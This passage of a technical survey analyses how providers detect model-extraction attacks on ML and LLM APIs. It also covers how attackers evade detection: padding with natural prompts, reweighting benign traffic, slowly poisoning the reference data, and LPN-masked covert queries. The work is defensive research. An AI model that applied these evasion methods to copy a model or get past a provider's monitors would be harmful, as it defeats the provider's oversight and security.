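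The martingale is slow to flag attacks. With 320 past windows to rank against, a week whose score beats all of them multiplies the stake by only about 9.4. Two such weeks give a factor of 89, just short of the 100 needed for a flag, so even an obvious attack takes three weeks to flag. In Khilar's tests, which spread the attack over 50 accounts, the two-scale detector typically caught an undisguised attack in week 1 with the weekly threshold and in week 3 with the martingale. When natural prompts made up half of each account's queries, the martingale's delay grew from 3 weeks to 15. In later weeks not used in the design, neither rule typically caught the padded attack within 16 weeks.

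Two extra weeks help the attacker. Khilar estimates that a small surrogate model trained on the undisguised queries would have gained 8.8 percentage points on a test of school mathematics problems by the end of week 1, and 12.7 by the end of week 3. Khilar's best detector, which compares only the directions in which accounts deviate, would probably catch padded attacks sooner, but it has not been combined with the martingale.

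### What long memories cost the provider

Accumulating evidence takes almost no memory, since a running total is one number per account. The monitor needs storage mainly for the queries in the current window and the past traffic it compares them with. Chen and colleagues calculated the cost of keeping 100 hours of queries from a customer who sends the maximum of 1,800 a minute, which comes to 10.8 million queries. The monitor stores each query as 256 numbers, so they take up 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about $0.14 a month to store at 2019 prices. Storing most customers' queries would cost far less.

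Privacy is probably the tighter limit. Chen and colleagues warn that storing users' queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and partly for this reason they keep short encodings instead of whole images. The encodings reduce the exposure but still describe what a customer sent. Khilar adds that a statistic pooling all users' queries can also leak information about those users. A provider who deletes old queries and keeps only the totals avoids most of this, but can't recompute the totals if the comparison data later turn out to be wrong.

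### When slow growth enters the reference

All of this assumes that the reference, the past traffic that the monitor compares new traffic with, contains no attack queries. A provider who updates the reference regularly may add the attacker's earlier queries to it. Liu and colleagues tested this by mixing extraction queries into the reference and setting the threshold again. The table shows the share of windows that raised an alarm, averaged over the fourteen pairs of attack and benign sources for one random seed.

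| Extraction queries in the reference | Benign windows (false alarms) | 5% attack share | 10% attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The mixture rule for the MMD explains nearly every number. If extraction queries make up a fraction $\kappa$ of the reference and $\rho$ of the window, the distance between the two is

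$$|\rho - \kappa|\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is again the distance between pure attack traffic and benign traffic. Only the gap between the two fractions matters. Four cells of the table have a gap of five points, and their alarm rates are 59.7%, 62.7%, 57.4% and 62.6%. When the fractions are equal, the attack disappears. Benign windows, meanwhile, look as unusual next to a contaminated reference as an attack does next to a clean one.

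Light contamination is harder to notice than heavy contamination, which makes the monitor flag most benign windows. At 1% contamination, the false-positive rate stayed at 1.1%, while detection at a 5% share fell by almost half.

A single account would struggle to supply even 1% of a large provider's reference queries. If the reference held ten million queries, 1% would be 100,000, as many as an entire attack on an image classifier uses. The danger is greater when the service is small, when the attacker has many accounts, or when the monitor compares an account with its own past, although none of the monitors described here does this.

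Monitors that compare queries with the victim's training data avoid the problem, because customers don't write that data. But these monitors can't adapt when honest customers start sending different queries. Pal and colleagues suggest that when the security team judges an alarm to be false, the provider might add that user's queries to VarDetect's training data and retrain it. This would reduce false alarms, but if a reviewer wrongly dismissed an alarm, VarDetect would be trained on the attacker's queries as examples of normal use.

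Khilar tested gradual growth on real chat logs. The 50 attacking accounts increased their volume steadily over the eight weeks before the test, so their queries entered both the reference and the past scores the monitor uses to set its threshold. The table compares this with the same attack starting at full volume, in later weeks not used in the design.

| Detector | Attack starts at full volume | Attack grows over eight weeks |
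|---|---|---|
| Comparison of directions | 98% | 32% |
| Two-scale, threshold from the eight preceding weeks | 79% | 32% |
| Two-scale, threshold from all earlier weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Highest score among up to 20 suspicious groups | 89% | 0% |

A longer history gave no protection. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate is the 99th percentile of past scores, so the attack's own scores can set it if the attack is present in more than 1% of past windows. Eight contaminated weeks would make up less than 1% of the history only if it covered more than 800 weeks, or about 15 years.

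Keeping a frozen copy of the reference from a period the provider trusts only partly restores detection. In Khilar's development weeks, the slow build-up cut the two-scale detector's detection rate from 95% to 12%. A frozen reference raised it only to 44%, with false alarms in 5.2% of windows instead of the intended 1%. Freezing falls short partly because honest traffic changes over time. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks.

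Khilar therefore recommends keeping frozen references alongside the regularly updated ones and checking how the thresholds drift. Liu and colleagues give similar advice, including a trusted starting reference and controlled updates, but tested none of it. The evidence that such audits work is weak so far. Khilar's automatic check, which tracks the growing gap between scores against the frozen and updated references, caught 3% of the slow attacks. A widening gap shows that traffic has changed, but someone still has to find out whether customers or an attacker caused it.

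### What the attacker pays in calendar time

An attacker doesn't have to stay hidden forever, only until the surrogate is good enough. Suppose ordinary traffic fills a weekly window and the attacker adds $r$ useful queries a week, a small share of the total. For the best possible test, the evidence per week grows with the square of that share, so it is about $k r^2$ for some constant $k$. Collecting $N$ useful answers takes $N/r$ weeks, and the total evidence by then is

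$$k r^2 \cdot \frac{N}{r} = k N r.$$

Halving the pace of an attack halves the total evidence it leaves. To keep that total below Wald's limit of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, the attacker needs at least $kN^2/\ln(1/\alpha)$ weeks, so collecting twice as many answers takes four times as long. A provider who only adds up weekly MMD scores does worse, because those scores shift with the square of the attack's share of queries, and the evidence they carry is proportional to the fourth power of that share. Against such a provider, collecting twice as many answers would take only about 2.5 times as long.

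At a 5% attack share, a single account sending 1,500 queries a week takes about 15 months to complete the 67 windows needed for 5,000 useful answers. Sending more queries a week shortens this but costs more money.

Over such a period the provider may replace the victim model. If it did so every six months, the account above would collect its 5,000 answers from three versions, and the surrogate would learn from answers that don't always agree. The harm to the attack depends on the attacker's goal. A cheap substitute might not suffer, since later versions presumably give better answers, but adversarial examples have to fool the version now in service, so old answers lose value with each replacement. None of the detector tests described here included a change of victim model partway through an attack, so the size of the loss is unknown.

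A replacement can also help the attacker. The saved copies that HODA relies on belong to one version of the victim, so after a replacement the provider has to start each account's histogram again. An account that was halfway to an alarm then starts from zero, unless the provider carries a running total across versions. The text-window test doesn't use the victim, so its evidence remains valid after the change.

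## How many useful queries can be hidden in ordinary traffic

The attackers described so far faced particular monitors, and a better monitor might have caught them. Some limits hold for every possible monitor. They depend on how much the attacker's queries differ from those of honest customers, and on how many of the customers' queries would be useful to an attacker. Khilar uses standard statistical arguments to derive several of these limits for groups of accounts, and most of those also apply to a single account.

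### Attackers who behave exactly like some customers

Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of honest accounts send queries with exactly the same joint distribution as the attacker's. Any monitor that judges only the queries then raises an alarm for the attacker with the same probability as for these customers. They are a fraction $\pi$ of the honest accounts, so if the monitor's false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$,

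$$\alpha \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest}] \;\ge\; \pi\,\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{attacker}],$$

and the detection rate is at most $\alpha/\pi$. If 20% of customers behave like the attacker and the provider tolerates 1% false positives, no monitor can detect the attacker more than 5% of the time. Even to reach 5%, the provider would have to spend all its false alarms on these customers and never flag anyone else. Watching for longer doesn't help if the match lasts and the 1% covers the whole period.

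The bound limits detection only when attackers imitate a common kind of customer. When $\pi$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the bound allows a detection rate of 100%. In Khilar's chat logs, users who mostly sent the kind of query the attacker wanted made up about 0.25% of honest accounts. A provider could flag every such account and stay well below 1% false positives, but in a service with 100,000 accounts it would wrongly flag about 250 customers.

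A provider unwilling to do that could still look for a rise in the number of such accounts. But the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16 around the average of 250. Khilar calculates that an attacker could add about 14 accounts of this kind for twelve weeks before the best possible test of the count would be expected to detect them.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap, over all the tests the provider might run, between the probability of an alarm for the attacker and for the customers being imitated. The detection rate is then at most

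$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi} + \varepsilon.$$

### The least visible way to ask for more

An attacker usually wants more useful queries than an ordinary customer sends. Let $S$ be the set of useful queries, let $p$ be the share of benign traffic that falls in $S$, and suppose the attacker wants a larger share $c$. The evidence that each query gives to the best possible test is the divergence $D$ between the attacker's distribution $Q$ and the benign distribution $P_b$. For any $Q$ that puts a share $c$ of its queries in $S$, the divergence splits into

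$$D = c\ln\frac{c}{p} + (1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p} + c\,D_S + (1-c)\,D_{\text{rest}},$$

where $D_S$ is the divergence between the attacker's useful queries and the customers' useful queries, and $D_{\text{rest}}$ is the same for all other queries.

The attacker can bring the last two terms to zero by drawing both kinds of query exactly as customers do. The first two terms remain, because they come from the change in proportions alone. The least visible stream is therefore benign traffic reweighted towards the useful region:

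$$Q^* = c\,P_b(\,\cdot \mid S) + (1-c)\,P_b(\,\cdot \mid \text{not } S).$$

The useful queries in the reweighted stream are the kind that customers send, unlike questions from a published dataset hidden among cover queries.

The useful queries in Khilar's test were about mathematics and made up $p = 1.48\%$ of the logs. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, Wald's test raises an alarm when its running total reaches $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$, which takes about $4.61/D$ queries on average.

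| Share of useful queries | Divergence per query | Average queries until an alarm | Useful queries by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00084 | 5,500 | 110 |
| 3% | 0.0061 | 750 | 23 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 175 | 9 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 21 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.42 | 3 or 4 | 2 |

When useful queries make up 15% of the traffic, each one adds 2.32 to the test's running total and each remaining query subtracts 0.15, so three useful queries among the first 18 can trigger an alarm. At 3%, about twice the benign rate, the test needs roughly 750 queries to detect the excess.

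### The square-root law

When $c$ is close to $p$, the divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{(c-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Over $n$ queries, the attacker sends $m = n(c-p)$ more useful queries than a customer would, so the evidence adds up to $m^2/\big(2p(1-p)n\big)$. It stays below $\ln(1/\alpha)$ as long as

$$m \le \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

The number of extra useful queries an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the total number of queries, as it did for the MMD. The MMD result covered one statistic and a fixed set of attack queries, but this one holds when the monitor uses the best possible test and the attacker uses the best possible disguise.

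Khilar calculates how many useful queries an attacker can hide in 1,640 queries a week over twelve weeks, or 19,680 in all. Customers who sent that many would include about 291 useful ones. The attacker can include about 51 more, which raises the useful share from 1.48% to 1.74%.

The 291 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 17, so the 51 extra queries amount to three standard deviations. The square root comes from this chance variation, which grows with the square root of the number of queries. Adding 51 is unsafe for the attacker, because Wald's test would, on average, have raised its alarm by that point. A provider that counted the useful queries at the end of the twelve weeks, with a 1% false-positive rate, would catch the attacker about three quarters of the time. To keep the chance of being caught at 5%, the attacker could add only 11 or 12.

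The extra queries matter less over longer periods. Collecting 5,000 useful answers within this limit takes about 324,000 queries, compared with 338,000 for an attacker who adds no extra queries. The 324,000 queries would take nearly four years at 1,640 a week, and they amount to about 65 per useful query, more than three times the ratio for a stream with a 5% attack share.

The number of useful queries an attacker can hide therefore depends mostly on the benign rate $p$. If a tenth of ordinary queries were useful, an attacker could collect 5,000 useful answers from 50,000 queries while sending the same mix of queries as customers. An attacker who wants to copy a model's everyday behaviour may find nearly every ordinary query useful, and would then have to hide only the volume.

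### What the calculation assumes

This calculation assumes the monitor has data on which accounts to watch, which queries are useful, how often customers send them, and what share the attacker is aiming for. Real monitors have much less to work with. Khilar built the reweighted stream with a useful share of 50%, which the ideal test would catch after three or four queries, but the three main detectors caught it in at most 4% of the 17 later weeks. A surrogate trained on the stream also learned much less than one trained on an undisguised attack.

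The best of the three detectors ranked windows containing the stream above benign ones (AUC 0.97), but their scores were not high enough to cross a threshold set for 1% false alarms. Part of that ranking came from how Khilar assembled the attacking accounts, because accounts filled with random real prompts also produced an AUC of 0.88.

The calculation also idealises the attacker by assuming it can draw useful queries exactly as customers write them. Khilar asked a small language model to rewrite school mathematics problems in the voice of real users, but a classifier could still separate the rewrites from real prompts almost perfectly, and only 7.9% passed as user-like. A larger model might write better imitations. The calculation also treats queries as independent. Real customers ask follow-up questions, so a stream of unrelated prompts could reveal the attacker even if each prompt were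 authentic. Khilar's appendix extends the formula to sessions in which each query depends on the one before.

Customers with unusual work cause false alarms here too. With a 15% target, Wald's test would flag a student whose queries were 15% mathematics after about 21 queries, as quickly as it would flag the attacker. A provider that avoids this by comparing each account with the most similar honest customers is again limited by the bound $\alpha/\pi$.

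### Queries that look random to any efficient program

So far we have assumed that the provider has unlimited computing power, but a real monitor has to finish its test in a reasonable time. Cryptographers have used this limit to design extraction queries that differ greatly from benign ones, although under a standard assumption no efficient program can detect the difference.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes extraction as an instance of learning with membership queries, in which a learner chooses inputs to an unknown function and sees the outputs. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) adds an eavesdropper who sees every query and answer. A learner is covert if an efficient program given only random examples (random inputs and the function's outputs on them) can produce a transcript that no efficient test can distinguish from the learner's.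 The eavesdropper then learns nothing from watching that it could not have learned from random examples. The paper's general definition lets the eavesdropper choose the function, so a provider gains no advantage from knowing its own model.

The definition is interesting only when random examples aren't enough to learn the function efficiently, because otherwise the learner can send random inputs and has no strategy to conceal. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) points out that covert learning in this sense must therefore rely on the assumption that some problem is computationally hard.

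Canetti and Karchmer use Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), the problem of recovering a secret string of bits $s$ from a random matrix of bits $A$ and the result $As \oplus e$, where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2 and $e$ is noise that flips a small share of the bits. Anyone could recover $s$ by solving linear equations if there were no noise, but with noise no known method does so efficiently when the strings are long. Cryptographers also assume that the result looks completely random to any efficient program.

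In the simplest example, the victim computes a parity of its input, $V(x) = \langle k, x\rangle$ modulo 2, and flips the answer with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the length of the input. The attacker wants the secret $k$. An input with a single 1 in position $i$ would reveal the $i$-th bit of $k$ unless the victim flipped the answer, but sending all $n$ such inputs would be very conspicuous.

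The attacker instead begins with $n$ uniformly random inputs, makes them the columns of a matrix $X$, and records the answers as $y$. To ask a revealing question $q$, the attacker picks sparse secret strings $s$ and $e$ and sends

$$\hat q = Xs \oplus e \oplus q.$$

By the LPN assumption, $Xs \oplus e$ looks random, so $\hat q$ does too. The attacker, who knows $s$, then adds $\langle y, s\rangle$ to the victim's answer:

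$$V(\hat q) \oplus \langle y, s\rangle = \langle k, q\rangle \oplus \text{noise}.$$

The noise combines the victim's random flips with the term $\langle k, e\rangle$. It makes the result right only slightly more than half the time (Canetti and Karchmer prove a rate above 0.501), so the attacker repeats the procedure with fresh secrets and takes a majority vote.

For a typical 100-bit secret $k$, the success rate is about 0.506, so recovering each bit by vote with 99% confidence takes around 40,000 repetitions of 200 queries, or about eight million queries. An attacker who sent the revealing inputs openly, five times each, would need 500. Strings of 100 bits are too short for LPN to be hard in practice, so a secure version would need even more queries.

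The same masking works on richer functions. Canetti and Karchmer apply it to any victim function from $n$ bits to one bit. They find the parities of a few input bits that correlate noticeably with the victim's output and combine them into a surrogate. On uniformly random inputs, the surrogate's error is at most four times that of the best polynomial-size decision tree, plus a small constant. This result needs a stronger assumption, that LPN is hard even for programs whose running time grows almost exponentially in a power of $n$.

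The attack also needs far more queries. The number grows roughly as $n^{4.8}$ times the number of input bits of interest. With 100 input bits, all of interest, and correlations of 0.1, that is hundreds of billions of queries before constant factors. Theorists call the attack efficient because the number of queries is polynomial, but any provider would notice that volume.

### The limit on observational defences

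*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) uses covert learning to prove a general result about monitors. An observational defence tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries, a broad category that includes all the stateful monitors above. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it detects and stops clients who are reverse-engineering the model. The main theorem covers victim models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. If the strong form of the LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound while meeting a basic form of completeness.

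The theorem is easy to understand when benign clients send uniformly random inputs. A complete monitor lets nearly all of them through. If it stopped masked streams noticeably more often, it would be an efficient program for telling LPN strings from random ones, which the assumption rules out. The attacker doesn't need to know how the monitor works or adapt to it, since the same queries pass every efficient monitor of this kind.

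Hardness assumptions can also help the provider. If a monitor could force every client to behave like a source of random examples, and the model were hard to learn from random examples, nobody could extract it efficiently. Karchmer shows how this reasoning gives provable security when a defence is both complete and sound. The theorem rules out this approach for small decision trees, because masked queries look like random examples but give the attacker much more information.

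A provider might respond by falsifying some answers. Canetti and Karchmer also have a version of covert learning for this case, in which the learner has some correct random examples and mixes test queries with the masked ones. The provider can't tell the two kinds of query apart, so it can't falsify only the answers to the masked ones. The learner either gets a good surrogate or notices the tampering and stops. To use this method for extraction, an attacker would need correct examples of the victim's behaviour from before the tampering began or from another source.

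### Why masked queries don't yet threaten large networks

The decision-tree theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. Masked queries look like such strings, so on an image classifier they would be pictures of random noise. VarDetect caught noise images more easily than any other attack queries, and customers of a language model don't send random characters. Karchmer extended the method to some product distributions, but only for functions that depend on a number of variables proportional to the logarithm of the input length. In a product distribution, each input bit is independent of the others but not necessarily equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neither result applies to photographs or sentences, because their pixels and words depend heavily on each other.

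The surrogate is also a poor match for what attackers want, because its error guarantee compares it with the best small decision tree, which probably approximates a large network very badly. Neither paper gives a covert way to learn a neural network that works on natural images or text.

Covert learning assumes a function that is hard to learn from random examples, so it may not suit large networks. Knockoff Nets copied models using random public photographs. In that setting, the attacker only has to find photographs close enough to what customers send, and encryption-like masking adds nothing.

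Anand and colleagues note that few new covert learning algorithms have followed the 2021 paper, and suggest that the need for hardness assumptions and the strict definition may explain this. Their own algorithms avoid hardness assumptions by giving the learner a second, private source of information about the function. In one simple example, the learner uses public random examples of a parity function to narrow it down to $2^k$ candidates, then finds the right one with $2^k$ private queries. The eavesdropper sees only the public examples and has to guess among the candidates. An attacker who extracts a model through one monitored account has no private source.

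### How the two kinds of limit fit together

The square-root law limits the attacker to a few dozen extra queries against a monitor with unlimited computing power. Covert learning allows millions without contradicting this limit, because its masked queries would not get past such a monitor.

In the parity example with 10,000-bit inputs, a uniformly random input contains 10,000 bits of randomness. Once the provider has seen $X$, a masked query contains only about 1,630 bits, which come from $s$, $e$ and the choice of question. The divergence is the difference, about 8,370 bits, or 5,800 in the natural-logarithm units of Wald's test, where 4.61 is enough for an alarm. A monitor that could try every possible $s$ would identify the attacker from a single masked query, because one $s$ would leave almost all zeros in $\hat q \oplus Xs$, but there are far too many strings for any computer to try.

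Both results fit the bound $\alpha/\pi + \varepsilon$. If the provider can run any test, $\varepsilon$ for the masked queries is close to 1 and the attacker has no protection. If the provider can run only efficient tests, $\varepsilon$ is negligible and stays negligible for any polynomial number of queries, so a practical monitor gains negligible evidence by keeping a running total. Reweighted benign traffic lacks this protection because anyone who knows which queries are useful can count them, and the evidence grows with every query.

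Because of this difference, a provider should not interpret every missed attack the same way. Khilar's detectors missed the 50% stream because they lacked information about where to look. Better information about accounts or the useful region would have helped them, but it would not help against masked queries without the secret $s$.

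## What evasion costs in queries and accuracy

Hiding an extraction attack is worthwhile only if it produces a better surrogate than the attacker would have had when the alarm went off. The most that evasion can gain is the difference between the surrogate's accuracy with no monitor and its accuracy when the provider blocks the account at the first alarm. The disguise reduces that gain, because the attacker has to use some queries as cover or accept answers that are less useful for training.

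### What a perfect disguise would be worth

Pal and colleagues measured both accuracies on small image classifiers, which are now only of historical interest. Each attacker could send up to 100,000 queries, and VarDetect blocked an attacker once the MMD crossed the threshold.

| Victim's task | Attack queries | Accuracy, no monitor | Accuracy, blocked | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
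| Clothing | random pixels | 25.33% | 7.56% | 17.8 |
| Clothing | perturbed images | 84.66% | 75.50% | 9.2 |
| Clothing | ImageNet photographs | 80.77% | 12.24% | 68.5 |
| Road signs | random pixels | 69.10% | 5.19% | 63.9 |
| Road signs | perturbed images | 90.44% | 54.07% | 36.4 |
| Road signs | ImageNet photographs | 84.45% | 6.74% | 77.7 |
| House numbers | random pixels | 50.71% | 14.57% | 36.1 |
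| House numbers | perturbed images | 71.12% | 41.38% | 29.7 |
| House numbers | ImageNet photographs | 82.49% | 15.67% | 66.8 |

The unmonitored figures for photographs come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 81.10%, 93.96% and 92.57%, but the appendix lists those three numbers as success rates of adversarial examples, so the main table probably has the wrong column. If so, the 92.57% given above for photographs against the house-number classifier should be 82.49%, and photographs are still the best queries for that task.

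Attackers who query with photographs gain the most from evasion, because VarDetect first checks an account when its queue of 100 queries is full, and by then these attackers have learned almost nothing. Perturbation attackers start with natural images from the victim's domain, which resemble ordinary queries and improve the surrogate a great deal. On the clothing task, they had probably learned most of what they ever would before the alarm, so perfect evasion could add only 9 points of accuracy.

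HODA's tests show a similar gain from evasion on photographs. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained a surrogate to 78.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 photographs from TinyImageNet, compared with 17% to 18% for surrogates trained on 100 answers. The provider can reduce this gain by returning less information. On CIFAR-100, the same attack reached 60.36% when the victim returned full probabilities and 32.88% when it returned only the top label. A surrogate trained on 100 answers reached 3% to 4%, so returning only labels cuts the gain from about 57 points to about 29.

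All these figures apply only if the provider blocks the account immediately. Pal and colleagues describe VarDetect's alarm as a signal for a security team to inspect the account. If the team took an hour to respond, an attacker querying at the maximum rate that Google's image service allowed in 2019 could send all 100,000 queries first and would have no reason to disguise them.

How much an attacker gains from evasion also depends on the goal. On clothing, adversarial examples made with the photograph attacker's surrogate fooled the victim 81.10% of the time without a monitor and 55.79% of the time after a block. Evading the block raised the success rate of these examples by 25 points, compared with 69 points for the surrogate's accuracy. The blocked surrogate classified clothes barely better than chance, so many of these examples probably fool the victim because the changes to the images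 are large, regardless of the surrogate.

### Turning overhead into accuracy

Overhead says how many queries the attacker sends for each useful one, but not how much worse the surrogate becomes. The two are easy to connect if the attacker has a fixed budget of $B$ queries and a known learning curve. Write $A(N)$ for the surrogate's accuracy after $N$ useful answers and $A_{\text{blocked}}$ for its accuracy when the provider blocks the account. With an attack share $\rho$, evasion costs

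$$A(B) - A(\rho B)$$

compared with an attack that nobody monitors, and it gains

$$A(\rho B) - A_{\text{blocked}}$$

compared with being caught.

Pal and colleagues trained surrogates on 10,000 to 30,000 answers, in steps of 5,000, and on 100,000. For an attacker who can send 100,000 queries, the five smaller sets correspond to attack shares of 10% to 30%. The table covers some of these sizes for randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and for the standard perturbation attack.

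| Victim's task | Attack queries | 100% useful | 25% useful | 15% useful | 10% useful | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | random photographs | 79.64% | 72.07% | 72.89% | 65.06% | 9.96% |
| Road signs | random photographs | 85.69% | 68.44% | 63.48% | 53.02% | 7.40% |
| House numbers | random photographs | 81.93% | 74.32% | 74.34% | 65.30% | 15.42% |
| Clothing | perturbed images | 84.66% | 81.53% | 79.65% | 80.86% | 75.50% |
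| Road signs | perturbed images | 90.44% | 81.00% | 79.80% | 73.99% | 54.07% |
| House numbers | perturbed images | 71.12% | 65.23% | 59.84% | 57.17% | 41.38% |

At an overhead of 10, the photograph attacker's surrogate loses about 15 points of accuracy on clothing and 33 on road signs. The road-sign task has 43 classes and the clothing task has 10, which may explain why the road-sign surrogate still needs more answers at this stage. With perturbed images of clothing, the loss at the same overhead is only 4 points. Evasion is still unattractive there, because the attacker would send 90,000 cover queries to end up 5 points above the blocked surrogate.

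Differences of a few points in this table mean little. With random photographs of clothing, accuracy fell from 72.89% to 69.67% as the budget grew from 15,000 to 30,000 answers, so chance variation between training runs must be at least that large.

In one case, the same paper shows both that an attacker passed and how accurate the surrogate would be. Against the road-sign classifier, VarDetect missed a stream in which 15% of the queries were ImageNet photographs chosen by an active-learning strategy. With 15,000 such answers, the surrogate reached 64.39% accuracy, compared with 84.45% for the full 100,000 and 6.74% after a block. The disguised attacker therefore kept about three quarters of the accuracy it would have had if every query had been useful. On clothing, the share had to be below 15% to pass, and a stream with 5% passed. With 5,000 useful answers, the surrogate would presumably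 fall somewhat below the 71.81% that the same strategy reached with 10,000. Even at 20 queries per useful answer, the attacker would probably still have a fairly good copy.

The loss is even smaller for adversarial examples. When the number of random photographs fell from 100,000 to 10,000, the examples' success rate on road signs fell from 94.56% to 83.50%, while the surrogate's accuracy fell three times as much. The success rate fell by 6 points on clothing and 10 on house numbers.

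The conversion assumes that cover queries don't help train the surrogate. This is roughly true when the attacker repeats a few images many times or uses cover queries on unrelated topics. It is false for Pal and colleagues' cover queries, which were images from the victim's own domain. The victim's outputs on such images are better training data than its outputs on unrelated photographs. An attacker with 90,000 different domain images could train on them alone and avoid the loss in the table. The table therefore applies to an attacker who has only a small number of domain images and uses them mainly as camouflage.

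### Surrogates that lack the skill

Khilar (2026) measured how much evasion hinders extraction attacks on text models. For each simulated attack, Khilar collected the prompts and answers that the attacker would obtain, trained a small language model (the surrogate) on them, and tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. The main surrogate, SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters, solved 14 of 400 problems (3.5%) before this training.

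The undisguised attack sends mathematics questions from MetaMathQA, a machine-generated dataset. The padded version replaces half of these questions with prompts from real chat logs. The table shows the gain on GSM8K in percentage points, averaged over two training runs with different random seeds.

| Queries sent | Undisguised | Half natural prompts | Cost of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 (48% of the gain) |
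| 3,000 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 2.8 (27%) |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 3.8 (24%) |

The padded attacker lost accuracy because half its queries were natural prompts, which taught the surrogate nothing useful for the benchmark, as the conversion from overhead assumes. A padded stream of 3,000 queries contains 1,500 mathematics questions, and it improved accuracy about as much as 1,000 undisguised ones.

The same figures give a rough estimate for a more heavily diluted attack. If only 5% of 10,000 queries are useful, the surrogate gets 500 mathematics questions, as many as the padded stream of 1,000 contained, and would gain about 4 points instead of 16. The attacker would still not be safe, because the text-window test of Liu and colleagues caught 59.0% of windows at a 5% share.

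The least visible stream, real users' prompts reweighted so that half were about mathematics, reduced the surrogate's gain even more. The surrogate gained only 2.2 points from 3,000 queries, 79% less than from the undisguised attack. With 10,000 queries it gained 1.5 points, because the attacker's pool held only 2,933 mathematics prompts and the attacker had to reuse them and fill most of the stream with other prompts. When Khilar counted only prompts that resembled GSM8K problems as useful, 972 remained, and the surrogate gained 1.1 points.

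Part of this loss may come from a difference in the training answers. The undisguised surrogate learned from the dataset's worked solutions, while the disguised one learned from ChatGPT's replies to the users in the logs. If the worked solutions are closer to the answers the benchmark scores highly, the experiment overstates the loss caused by the disguise.

An attacker without enough natural mathematics prompts could try to write some. Khilar had a small language model rewrite 5,000 school problems in the voice of real users, but a classifier detected most of them. The surrogate gained 3.5 points from just the 213 that passed at the first attempt. Khilar then drew a new sample from all the rewrites, favouring those that looked most like real users' prompts. This attack passed every detector and gained 4.4 points, or 42% of the undisguised attack's gain. No other attack that passed every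 detector gained more. But the sample relied so heavily on a few convincing rewrites that it was worth only about 151 different ones.

In another version, each attacking account copied a week of queries from a real user who often asked about mathematics, and replaced the mathematics questions with rewrites. The surrogate gained 3.5 points from 1,891 queries. Detectors that examine the content of queries missed this attack, but a detector that counted accounts sending mostly mathematics caught it 58% of the time.

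The ranking of the disguised attacks is uncertain, because the gap between 2.2 and 4.4 points is only nine problems out of 400 and there were only two training runs. The gap between them and the undisguised attack's 10.4 points is much more reliable. Khilar also took all answers from datasets and logs instead of querying a live victim, and used only this one surrogate to measure how much disguise weakens the attack when the surrogate lacks the skill.

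### Surrogates that already have the skill

With a more capable surrogate, disguising the queries neither lowered accuracy nor required more queries. Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with 500 million parameters, solved about a third of the GSM8K problems before training. Khilar trained it on 100 to 900 queries, with three seeds for each setting.

| Queries sent | Mathematics only | Half natural prompts | Natural-looking mathematics |
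|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 300 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| 900 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 |

The gains vary by up to about two points between seeds, so the table shows no effect from padding or sending more queries. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters behaved similarly on harder problems. It gained 12.0 points from 1,000 queries and 11.6 from 4,000, and padding reduced those gains by 0.6 and 2.0 points in single runs.

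Khilar concludes that these models could already do the mathematics and learned only the answer format, for which a hundred examples are enough. An attack this small is also hard to detect, even without disguise. A hundred queries would make up less than 7% of one window in the text-window test. An account that sent nine a week, just below the minimum that Khilar's monitors examine, would need about 11 weeks to send them all.

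The attacker loses little by evading the monitor here, mostly because the attack extracts little that the attacker lacks, so the small loss matters less than it seems. Public datasets of worked solutions teach the same format, and Khilar's own attack used one.

### What the attacker has when the alarm comes

Padding may only delay detection, and accuracy at a fixed number of queries does not account for this. Khilar therefore also compared how much the 360-million-parameter surrogate would have gained by the week when a detector typically first raised an alarm, assuming 1,640 queries a week spread over 50 accounts.

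| Detector | Attack | First alarm, development weeks | First alarm, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale | undisguised | week 1 (8.8 points) | week 1 (8.8 points) |
| Two-scale | half natural prompts | week 3 (9.5 points) | none within 16 weeks |
| Comparison of directions | undisguised | week 1 (8.8 points) | week 1 (8.8 points) |
| Comparison of directions | half natural prompts | week 2 (7.9 points) | week 1 (5.6 points) |

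Against the comparison of directions, padding left the attacker worse off than no disguise, because half the queries were cover and the alarm still came almost as early. Against the two-scale detector in the development weeks, padding delayed the alarm by two weeks but added less than one point of accuracy. In the later weeks it delayed the alarm by at least 16 weeks, enough for a surrogate to gain more accuracy than the undisguised attack did before its first alarm. Padding can therefore help or hurt the attacker, depending on the monitor, which the attacker may not know.

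The alarms in this table come from the weekly threshold. The conformal test martingale takes longer to raise an alarm, so padding might help an attacker more against it than the last row suggests.

### How papers count the cost

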